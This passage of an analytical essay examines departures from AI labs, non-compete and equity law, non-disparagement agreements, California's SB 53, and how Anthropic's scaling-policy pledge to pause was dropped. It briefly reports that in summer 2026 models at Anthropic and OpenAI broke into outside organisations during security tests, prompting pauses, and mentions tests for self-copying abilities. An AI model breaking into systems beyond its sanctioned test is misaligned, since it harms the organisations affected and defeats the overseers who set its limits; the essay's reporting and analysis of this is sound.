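Sharma left in February, and Zarkesh and Coxon left within weeks of each other in late summer. They had worked in different parts of the company, and none of them left as part of a group that went on to found a stricter lab. So the cycle in which a sect becomes a church and a new sect splits from it has not repeated at Anthropic. Zarkesh's complaint also doesn't fit that cycle, because a stricter sect would cut itself off further from its surroundings, while he wants Anthropic to trust its rivals more.

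Many earlier dissenters at OpenAI also built organizations that did not compete with it. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team became METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Some who left around the time of the Anthropic split went to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and started the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used to calibrate his racing model. Brundage founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. People like these are easier to trace than those who left quietly, some of them under exit agreements that punished criticism.

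None of this adds to a count of new labs, but it can lower the average concern for safety among the labs that remain. In the hypothetical split, the share of safety-minded staff across both labs stayed at 20%. If the same 12 people joined non-profits instead, only the old lab would remain, and its share would be 12.5%.

Lack of money explains some of these choices, since a non-profit can start without a data centre. But Coxon and Zarkesh both think the race itself is the danger, which gives them a strong reason not to start another competitor. The concern that led people to found Anthropic in 2021 may now discourage people who share it from founding similar labs. If so, it can't spread through new labs and has to spread by persuasion, much as the Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, could grow only by winning converts.

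Evaluators and campaigners are, roughly, trying to win converts. In the terms used for villages and fishing crews, they rely on horizontal copying instead of vertical inheritance. They can work on every lab at once, and in most of the racing models they do less harm than an extra competitor because they don't add a team to the race. But they have little power of their own. METR can test a model before release only if the lab provides it, and a lab that dislikes the results can refuse next time unless a law or a promise to its rivals requires it to cooperate.

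## Contracts and laws that limit who can leave and found a lab

Dissenters at a lab can found another one only if their contracts and the law allow it. Employers use four main tools to make leaving harder or to keep former employees quiet.

| Instrument | What it does to a would-be founder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clause | Bars her from joining or starting a competitor for a set time, often within a set area | Void in California |
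| Unvested or revocable equity | Costs her shares she hasn't yet earned, or lets the company cancel shares she has | A new employer or investor can make up the loss |
| Trade-secret suit | Lets her old employer ask a court for damages and for an order keeping her off certain work | The employer has to show that she took or used something secret |
| Non-disparagement agreement | Forbids her to criticise the old employer | Doesn't stop her from founding anything |

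Trade-secret law applies in California too. The engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project with several colleagues to found Otto, which Uber bought for $680 million. Google sued Uber in 2017, and the judge barred Levandowski from working on the disputed technology long before any trial. Uber settled for $245 million, and an arbitration panel issued an interim award requiring Levandowski to pay Google $127 million. Founders of an AI lab who bring their old lab's training methods with them run the same risk, and a court order in the first year could bar the most knowledgeable founder from the work that investors paid for.

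### Michigan's accidental experiment

Most of the research concerns non-competes, because American states differ in whether their courts enforce them. But comparing states is risky, because Silicon Valley and Boston differ in many ways besides contract law.

In March 1985, Michigan's legislature accidentally repealed a 1905 rule that made non-competes void, while revising the state's antitrust statutes. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention non-competes, and a local lawyer recalled that "we were not even thinking about noncompete language". Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used the repeal to test whether non-competes keep people in their jobs.

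Marx and colleagues followed inventors who, before the repeal, had patented in Michigan or in one of ten other states that didn't enforce non-competes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After 1985, job changes became less frequent in Michigan relative to the other states. Mobility in Michigan didn't fall in absolute terms, but it failed to rise as it did elsewhere. A 2008 draft of the study, which covered 98,468 inventors, put the relative drop at 19.8% for people outside car companies. *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (Carlino, 2021) gives the published figure as 8%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

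The effect was stronger for specialists. In the draft, inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a few technical fields had a further 12.4% drop. A programmer with general skills can move to a company that doesn't compete with her employer, but a speech-recognition scientist usually can't. Someone who knows how to train very large language models has the same problem, and any lab of the same kind that she founds is by definition a competitor.

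One Michigan lawyer rated the enforceability of non-competes at 1 out of 10 before the state repealed its ban on them, 8 just afterward, and between 4 and 6 once judges had tired of them. Employers also found that non-competes protected them from losing staff but prevented them from hiring other companies' staff. Carlino cites later work by Marx and others which found that the repeal increased moves out of the state, so a barrier in one place can move a founding elsewhere without preventing it.

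Non-competes can also limit job moves through fear and ignorance. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2024) made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters and varied the non-compete terms at random. Removing the clause increased moves between competing employers by 30–57%, with no sign that it led to information leaks. Many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the company wrote to them after the job ended. AI researchers who found a company are likely to have lawyers, so ignorance should matter less to them than to the colleagues they hope to bring along.

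### Fewer spin-offs, and larger ones

*Screening Spinouts?* (Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara, 2018) studied the founding of firms rather than job changes, using data on 5.5 million new firms. It singled out spin-offs that stayed in their parent company's industry, since a parent has little reason to sue a former employee who starts an unrelated business.

To separate the effect of non-competes from everything else that differs between states, they used law firms as a comparison group. American courts don't enforce non-competes against departing lawyers in any state. If stricter enforcement matters, it should widen the gap between spin-offs and other new firms in most industries but not in law. (The law-firm splits that Campbell and colleagues studied therefore happened without this barrier, which may be one reason they could find so many.)

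A 2014 draft by Starr and colleagues gives the size of the effects. For each one-point increase in their index of enforcement:

- the entry rate of same-industry spin-offs fell by about 0.13 percentage points
- the spin-offs that did form had 1.1% more employees at the start
- their chance of surviving the first year rose by 0.12 percentage points

The survival and growth advantages largely disappeared after about three years. In the published version, founders of spin-offs in strict states had also earned more in their previous jobs. Starr and colleagues conclude that barriers deter people with weaker ideas or fewer resources from leaving, so the average spin-off looks better.

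Carlino re-examined Michigan's 1985 repeal and found no effect on the rate at which new businesses opened, and in some comparisons a rise in the jobs they created. The two results are compatible, because Carlino counted new establishments in every industry, most of which a non-compete wouldn't affect, and Starr and colleagues also found no effect on the entry of firms that weren't same-industry spin-offs. But his result suggests that the spin-offs that non-competes prevent are too few to show up in a state's totals.

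Two broader studies support the findings of Starr and colleagues. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used changes in many states' laws and found that stricter enforcement led to more spending on research but fewer patents, less movement of inventors and fewer new businesses. Baslandze and Vardishvili (2025), in *Born Different*, identified 18,012 firms whose first patent listed an inventor from another firm, and found fewer of them in states with stricter enforcement. In their economy-wide model, a parent firm's innovation drops by about 13 percentage points when an inventor leaves to found a firm, and recovers over about five years. Abolishing non-competes in the model still raises annual growth by 0.10 percentage points, because the new firms are unusually innovative.

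Baslandze and Vardishvili count faster innovation as a gain, but in most of the racing models an extra capable competitor makes the race more dangerous. Under those models, a strict non-compete law might make the industry safer by preventing new labs from forming, whether they are careless or focused on safety like Anthropic.

So barriers seem both to reduce the number of splits and to select for founders with more resources. I found no evidence in this research that they select for conviction. In Klepper and Thompson's model, raising the founding cost k leaves only the people with the strongest disagreements, but only if everyone can afford k equally easily. In practice, a researcher who badly wants to leave over safety but has no investors may stay, while a famous one with a mild disagreement and a billion dollars on offer leaves.

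### The law in late 2026

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century. Its courts don't let employers avoid this by choosing another state's law in the contract, and since January 2024 a statute has extended the ban to contracts signed elsewhere. The most relevant exception is that someone who sells a business can validly promise the buyer not to compete with it. So OpenAI couldn't have used an ordinary non-compete to stop the founders of Anthropic in 2020, and Anthropic can't use one against its own staff in California now.

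The rest of the United States briefly looked likely to follow. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes, which it estimated would affect about 18% of American workers. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August, before it took effect, according to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Strategy On Noncompetes*. Under new leadership, the FTC dropped its appeal on 5 September 2025, according to Becker’s ASC's *What’s the status of the federal noncompete ban?* It removed the rule from the federal code on 12 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *FTC Revisiting Negative Option Rule And Withdrawing CARS And Non-Compete Rules*. The FTC now pursues individual employers instead, and one of its first targets was a pet cremation company with nearly 1,800 staff under non-competes.

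This matters less to AI labs than to most employers because so many of their American staff work in California, but it does matter to researchers elsewhere in the country, whose freedom to leave and found a lab still depends on their state's laws.

Britain is the main place where a leading lab uses non-competes. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, held some staff to non-competes of six months, or a year for some senior researchers, while continuing to pay them. After a year away, a researcher may know only methods that are several generations of models out of date. A group planning to leave together has to keep its plans and investors in place until the last member's non-compete expires.

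English courts enforce a non-compete clause only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest of the employer. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) notes that such interests can include keeping a key workforce stable, which is directly relevant to a faction that wants to leave together. English law sets no maximum length and doesn't require employers to pay staff during the restriction, so DeepMind exceeds the legal requirement by paying them.

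The British government plans to limit non-competes but has not said how. In September 2026 a group of British technology founders and investors wrote to the government asking it to curb non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave, in which an employee stays on the payroll but does no work. On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*. In the November Budget the government repeated the promise and said that the changes would apply across the whole economy. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) lists questions the Budget left open, including whether there will be a ban or a cap, when it will start, and whether it will cover existing contracts. The government says it will set out its position in early 2027.

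Whether the reform affects AI researchers will depend on the details. Withers' *The Competition And Markets Authority Publishes Response On Reform Of Non-compete Clauses* (2026) explains that the competition regulator prefers to ban non-competes for people below a salary threshold and limit their length for people above it. Researchers at DeepMind would almost certainly be above the threshold. One option in the government's working paper is a three-month cap, which would free a researcher bound for a year nine months sooner. But if the law did not also limit garden leave, a lab could replace a long non-compete with a long notice period.

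### What a leaver's shares are worth

In California, equity helps keep employees from leaving to start or join a rival lab, as non-competes do elsewhere. An AI lab typically grants shares that vest, or are earned in stages, over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares.

Suppose a researcher was granted shares now worth $8 million that vest evenly over four years, and she has worked at the company for two. She has $200,000 in savings and can't sell her shares because the company is private. Then the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff. She sells half of her vested shares for $2 million and keeps $1.2 million after 40% tax.

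| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $0.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Vested shares she still holds | $4 million | $2 million |
| Unvested shares | $4 million | $4 million |
| Loss if she leaves and keeps her vested shares | $4 million | $4 million |
| Loss if she leaves and the company cancels them too | $8 million | $6 million |

If she leaves after the sale, she still forfeits the $4 million, but she can go without a salary for a decade. Before the sale, she would have left with savings for a year or two and some shares she couldn't spend. She is also less exposed to the company, because it can't cancel shares she has already sold.

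She might recover the loss at a new lab. If her stake there would be worth $10 million if the lab succeeds and nothing otherwise, she breaks even at a 40% chance of success. A non-profit can't offer her such a stake, so unvested shares push dissenters towards competing labs rather than organisations that test or criticise AI labs.

If the old lab's share price triples before she decides, her unvested shares will be worth $12 million, and the same stake in a new lab wouldn't make up for losing them even if the new lab were certain to succeed. A colleague who joined two years earlier with the same number of shares has vested all of them. They are worth $24 million, and he would lose no shares by leaving unless the company has given him new grants to keep him. A rising valuation therefore makes it easier for early staff to leave and harder for recent hires. Early staff are also the people whose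 departure would probably hurt the parent most, and the most likely to remember what the lab promised at its founding.

A founder who keeps $24 million of shares in her old lab profits when it does well, which is odd for someone who left because she thought it reckless. She can sell them only when the company or the market allows it.

Staff at AI labs now have more frequent chances to sell their shares. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. Anthropic's stock market listing lets staff sell vested shares without waiting for a company-organised sale, once any initial ban on selling has expired. If many Anthropic researchers have been staying only for the money, more of them should leave over the next year or two. If few do, that would be mild evidence that they agree with the company, although new grants of listed shares are also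 a strong reason to stay.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI's exit documents put departing employees' vested shares at risk. Vox published parts of these documents in May 2024. They included a general release, in which employees gave up legal claims against OpenAI, and a promise never to criticise the company. Employees also couldn't reveal that they had made this promise.

OpenAI paid staff in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. According to a termination letter, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units they had already vested. Some had only seven days to accept their exit papers. Separate documents for the company that held the units, which Altman signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel vested units and let it decide who could take part in tender offers. A former employee could therefore keep her units but never be able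 to sell them.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox's documents made it harder to believe he hadn't known, though a chief executive may sign incorporation papers without reading every clause.

A threat like this can work without being carried out. If the researcher in the example, before any sale, thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel her $4 million, refusing to sign costs her $400,000 on average. Very few people would pay that for the right to criticise a former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign even though he expected to lose units he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth.

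Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and it released former employees from existing ones unless the obligation was mutual. In June it also agreed to let former staff sell in tender offers on the same terms as current staff. Former staff still had to keep company information confidential. The exception for mutual agreements may matter because senior people, who know the most, are also the most likely to have negotiated one.

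### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. After users of the forum LessWrong raised the question in the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said that former staff could disclose that they had signed such terms, though he admitted some earlier agreements had been unclear about this, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

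According to McCandlish, Anthropic never made vested equity depend on signing. If so, its terms were considerably milder than OpenAI's. Employees who left Anthropic without signing gave up severance pay, which is usually worth a few months' salary, while those leaving OpenAI believed they were risking all their vested equity.

Non-disparagement terms are common in American severance packages, so any employment lawyer might have added Anthropic's clause. Its founders need not have carried it over from OpenAI, as Phillips found new law firms carried over routines from their parent firms. Anthropic began removing the terms about two weeks after the OpenAI story broke and acknowledged them publicly only when outsiders asked. This timing suggests horizontal pressure acting on both labs at once. Anthropic, though founded over safety, had apparently not noticed the problem on its own.

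### Limits on speaking

Non-competes and unvested shares affect who leaves a lab, and non-disparagement agreements limit what former employees can tell others about it. Customers and recruits mostly see the safety measures a lab shows publicly. People who have just left are among the few who know how it handles safety in practice and no longer depend on it for a salary. A founder bound by a non-disparagement agreement also can't tell investors or recruits what was wrong at the old lab, which makes it harder to explain why a new lab founded over safety should exist.

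Former employees' silence is weaker evidence that a lab is careful if they have signed non-disparagement agreements. Suppose 30% of people who leave a careless lab have serious concerns, compared with 5% at a careful one, and that half of those with concerns speak up if they are free to, but only a tenth do if they have signed. If ten people leave a lab and none of them criticises it, an outsider who began by thinking the two kinds of lab equally likely should be about 80% confident that the lab is careful if the leavers were free to speak, but only 56% if they had signed. If the agreement is secret, the outsider will assume the leavers were free to speak and trust the lab too much.

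Labs have a fair reason to restrict some speech by former employees, who could reveal how to get around a model's safeguards or how the lab protects its models from theft. Confidentiality duties cover those disclosures. A ban on criticism covers far more, including facts that would embarrass the company without endangering anyone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of this speech. Developers of very large models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous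 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may fall outside it. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, customers or the public. A promise of silence like OpenAI's old one would no longer stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general, but it could still stop her from telling potential customers and recruits. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports received, but the details will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders may still not learn which lab a warning was about.

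## What became of the founding commitments

Agreements that keep former staff quiet make it hard for outsiders to judge a lab's safety practice, but its promises are easier to check. Anthropic dates its main safety policy and keeps old versions online, so anyone can compare its early promises with its current ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the lab's practice has changed, since a lab can drop a promise without becoming less careful, or keep one it no longer takes seriously.

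### The early texts and the current ones

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was that safety research needs the most capable models, so people who put safety first have to be able to work with them. It admitted that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, so it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable. It also kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research, and released it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

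The essay also promised commitments that outsiders could check. These came in September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models of the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. The company committed to this procedure:

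1. Test each model for level 3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips), and every three months.
2. Set the tests to trigger early, leaving a buffer of about six times the effective computing power before the real danger point.
3. If a model triggers the tests before the next level's safeguards are ready, pause training.
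4. Resume when the safeguards are in place, or when analysis shows that the tests were too strict.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in scaling policies, called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of Anthropic's own policy.

The main documents for late 2026 are the current policy and the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a critic's close reading of the prospectus.

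| Founding trait | 2021–2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as purpose | A major reason the company exists | Charter still commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Caution about the frontier | Doesn't publish capabilities research, so as not to speed up progress | Business plan depends on AI that improves itself, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Public-benefit status and Trust | Independent trustees will come to choose most of the board | They do, but the founders hold 50.1% of votes on most other matters |
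| Pledge to pause | Pause whenever safeguards lag behind abilities | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; "strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Money for a pause | Plan finances to allow one | No such item among the policy's governance commitments |

### Purpose and pace

The wording of the purpose has changed least, but it was always so broad that nearly any AI product could count as developing AI for humanity's benefit. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers write a prospectus to sell shares and prevent lawsuits, so it is a poor guide to what the staff believe.

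The company's attitude to speed has changed more. Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI builds better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. The 2023 essay had cited early signs of this loop as a reason to expect a dangerously fast transition.

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic warned that safety-minded labs could fall too far behind to do useful research. A later essay, *The Checklist*, repeats the argument that safety work depends on access to the most advanced technology. This argument justifies staying near the front but not setting the pace, and outsiders have no agreed way to tell which one a lab is doing. Matuschak objected that the 2023 essay didn't discuss incentives. He argued that the founders, funders and staff would all gain from going faster, and that anyone who claimed they would resist needed to explain how.

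Anthropic still holds models back at times, as it did with Claude in 2022. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations.

### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its stated mission and the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a body of five trustees with no financial stake, who would eventually choose a majority of the board. The Trust holds a special share that carries this power but no claim on profits.

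*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), reports that in October 2026, before the listing, the Trust had the right to elect four of seven directors. One of those seats was vacant, so the Trust temporarily lacked a majority. The directors split three to three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The listing added a share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four can presumably decide. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust now elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the nomination needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control.

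Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In their post, loops found no such power in the company's pre-listing charter and inferred that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust's own agreement, which is not public.

The founders' power shields the company from investors who want faster growth. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. But the Trust was also meant to check the founders, and it is now less able to do so. If the founders' concern for safety weakened, the remaining safeguard would be trustees who need the founders' approval to fill the deciding board seat.

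The Trust's membership has moved away from AI safety too. Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team, was one of the first trustees. Later additions include national security expert Richard Fontaine, law and governance expert Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### How Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

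As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

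Two situations still require it to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It must then match them.

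Neither condition applies when a careless rival is level with Anthropic, which is when the old pledge would have been the greatest burden. The condition about competitors is also harder to meet when there are more of them. If each rival independently has a 70% chance of adopting strong measures, the chance that all of them do so is 49% with two rivals and 24% with four.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak public case for collective action. Governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness. Finally, one company might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place alone, since the research group RAND had judged the strongest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if careful labs stopped while others carried on, the careless ones would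 set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic employee, argues that nobody should have read the policy as an unbreakable promise. He says Anthropic could always revise it and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The 2023 text only partly supports him. It allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. But a footnote ruled out using rivals' dangerous models to justify accepting danger from Anthropic's own models, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

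Critics object that a promise that lapses under competition is worth little, because competition is the main reason to make it. Every lab can also reason that pausing alone would achieve nothing, and if they all do, nobody pauses. But in Gan's racing model, a near-halt by one lab noticeably lowered the chance of catastrophe. Gan treats the labs as equally careful, though, so the model leaves out Anthropic's argument that its absence would leave the field to worse companies.

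The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that it rewrote the rule openly. It said it had considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, and had rejected this. It also added requirements to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outside experts review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals are dangerous too, the board and the Trust must both approve.

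### Rules that changed as they came into force

One sign of drift is a lab relaxing a rule just before it would apply. Readers can use the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the company's update page to check whether Anthropic has done this.

| Earlier rule | Change | Why the timing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Define tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model | Dropped in March 2025 | Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025 |
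| Protect level 3 models from theft by sophisticated insiders | Narrowed on 14 May 2025 | Same month |
| Pause if safeguards lag | Dropped on 24 February 2026 | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research |
| Treat AI that doubles the rate of progress as crossing the new research threshold | Narrowed in July 2026, to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown | Crossing it can trigger compulsory outside review |

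This pattern weakens the idea that written commitments bind a company, but there are innocent explanations. People examine a rule most closely, and discover its faults, when it is about to apply. The March 2025 update replaced the promise it dropped with a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic said it made the insider change because the few employees able to steal a model barely affected the risk.

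Oversight grew stronger in April 2026, when the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July the company stopped promising to show complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It instead promised them to at least 200 people, which is under 4% of its workforce. Everyone else with that clearance gets a lightly redacted version.

Anthropic has also admitted falling short of its own rules. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 the company finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design one set of tests around the sixfold buffer. It judged that the effect on safety was minimal. These are small lapses, and outsiders know about them because the company reported them.

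### Soldiers, spies and customers

The founding texts said little about military work, and Anthropic's usage policy at first restricted it. In June 2024 the company announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. That November it partnered with Palantir, a data company, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

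Anthropic's limits on how the US Department of Defense could use Claude became a public dispute in the same week that the company dropped its pledge to pause. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but in a statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which meant the company could lose customers that also supply the government, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days.

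Anthropic therefore gave up a pledge that might have hurt it badly later and kept a limit that did it some harm immediately. This is hard to explain as simple commercial drift. But the pledge was about whether to build a model at all, while the disputed uses were about what a customer might do with one. A lab can be flexible about development and still restrict how customers use its models.

The lab's commercial commitments now strongly affect the second. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. He also reports $131 billion on hand, enough to survive a long pause in training, though justifying a pause to suppliers and shareholders would be much harder.

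### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into outside organisations during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, where models learn by trial and reward, for several weeks. Zarkesh also credits the company with delaying its next large training run.

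OpenAI's pause was at least as broad. Axios reported in August that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning meant for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that after another incident in September, OpenAI suspended training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

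These pauses followed incidents, not a written threshold. They show that a lab can stop without a pledge, and that the pledge did not set Anthropic apart from OpenAI when something went wrong. But stopping after a break-in is easier to defend to investors than stopping because of an ambiguous test result, which the 2023 policy required.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Altman promised to match that commitment. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

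The essay is consistent with version 3 of the policy, and both can be read in opposite ways. A company might call for collective restraint because it believes restraining itself alone is useless, or because it wants credit for caution without giving anything up. Admitting evaluators is slight evidence for the first reading, since it exposes the company to criticism whatever its rivals do.

### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence over the same years

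OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building highly capable AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It has never done so. According to Leike, OpenAI also broke its 2023 promise of computing power for safety research. In January 2024 it removed its blanket ban on military uses. Its December 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

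In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, while its non-profit kept the power to appoint the board. Anthropic, which had split off from OpenAI, had already chosen that legal form as a commitment. OpenAI adopted it while loosening limits on what investors could earn.

Safe Superintelligence has kept its founding text, which contains no thresholds and no promise to pause. Its founders wrote that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead, but they have published no policy that outsiders could use to check this.

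| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules made to depend on rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared pressure or copying |
| More military work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared pressure |
| Paused training in summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Incidents at both labs |
| Gave up a wish not to speed up the field | Largely | Never adopted the policy | Never adopted the policy | Drift towards the parent |

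A change in both the parent and the offspring suggests a cause outside both. Google DeepMind makes that explanation more convincing because neither lab was formed by a group leaving it. The last row shows the change most likely to be drift in the offspring alone, but competition could have caused that change too, since the parent did not have the trait to lose.

### Did other labs copy Anthropic's policy?

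Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which rivals adopt each other's safeguards. In its February 2026 announcement, it claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, publishing its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The order of events is weak evidence of copying, since all three labs could have drawn on the same source. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic credits Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that became METR, with developing the general framework. The British government was also promoting such policies before its AI summit that November. Anthropic therefore took the idea from an outside group before other labs could copy it from Anthropic.

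Shared odd details that no common source explains would be better evidence of copying. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's biosafety-style levels. OpenAI graded each type of risk from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" for each. All three labs require certain safeguards for certain abilities, a rule they could also have got from ARC Evals. Anthropic probably hastened the rule's spread by going first, but the documents can't show that the other two wouldn't have adopted it otherwise.

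A stronger case for Anthropic's influence on practice is that OpenAI adopted separate classifiers for GPT-5, programs that screen for help with biological weapons, after Anthropic had begun using similar ones. But the two labs' models had reached similar levels of biological knowledge at about the same time, so both labs had the same reason to act.

Governments may have spread the labs' safety policies more reliably than imitation among labs did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Such laws stop a lab from quietly abandoning its framework altogether, but they don't require the pledge to pause, which Anthropic has since dropped.

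Exceptions for rivals' behaviour seem to have spread much as the frameworks did:

| Date | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Presents some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, effective only if all adopt them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Might adjust its requirements after a rival's high-risk release |
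| February 2026 | Anthropic | Makes the split between company plans and industry recommendations central to its policy |

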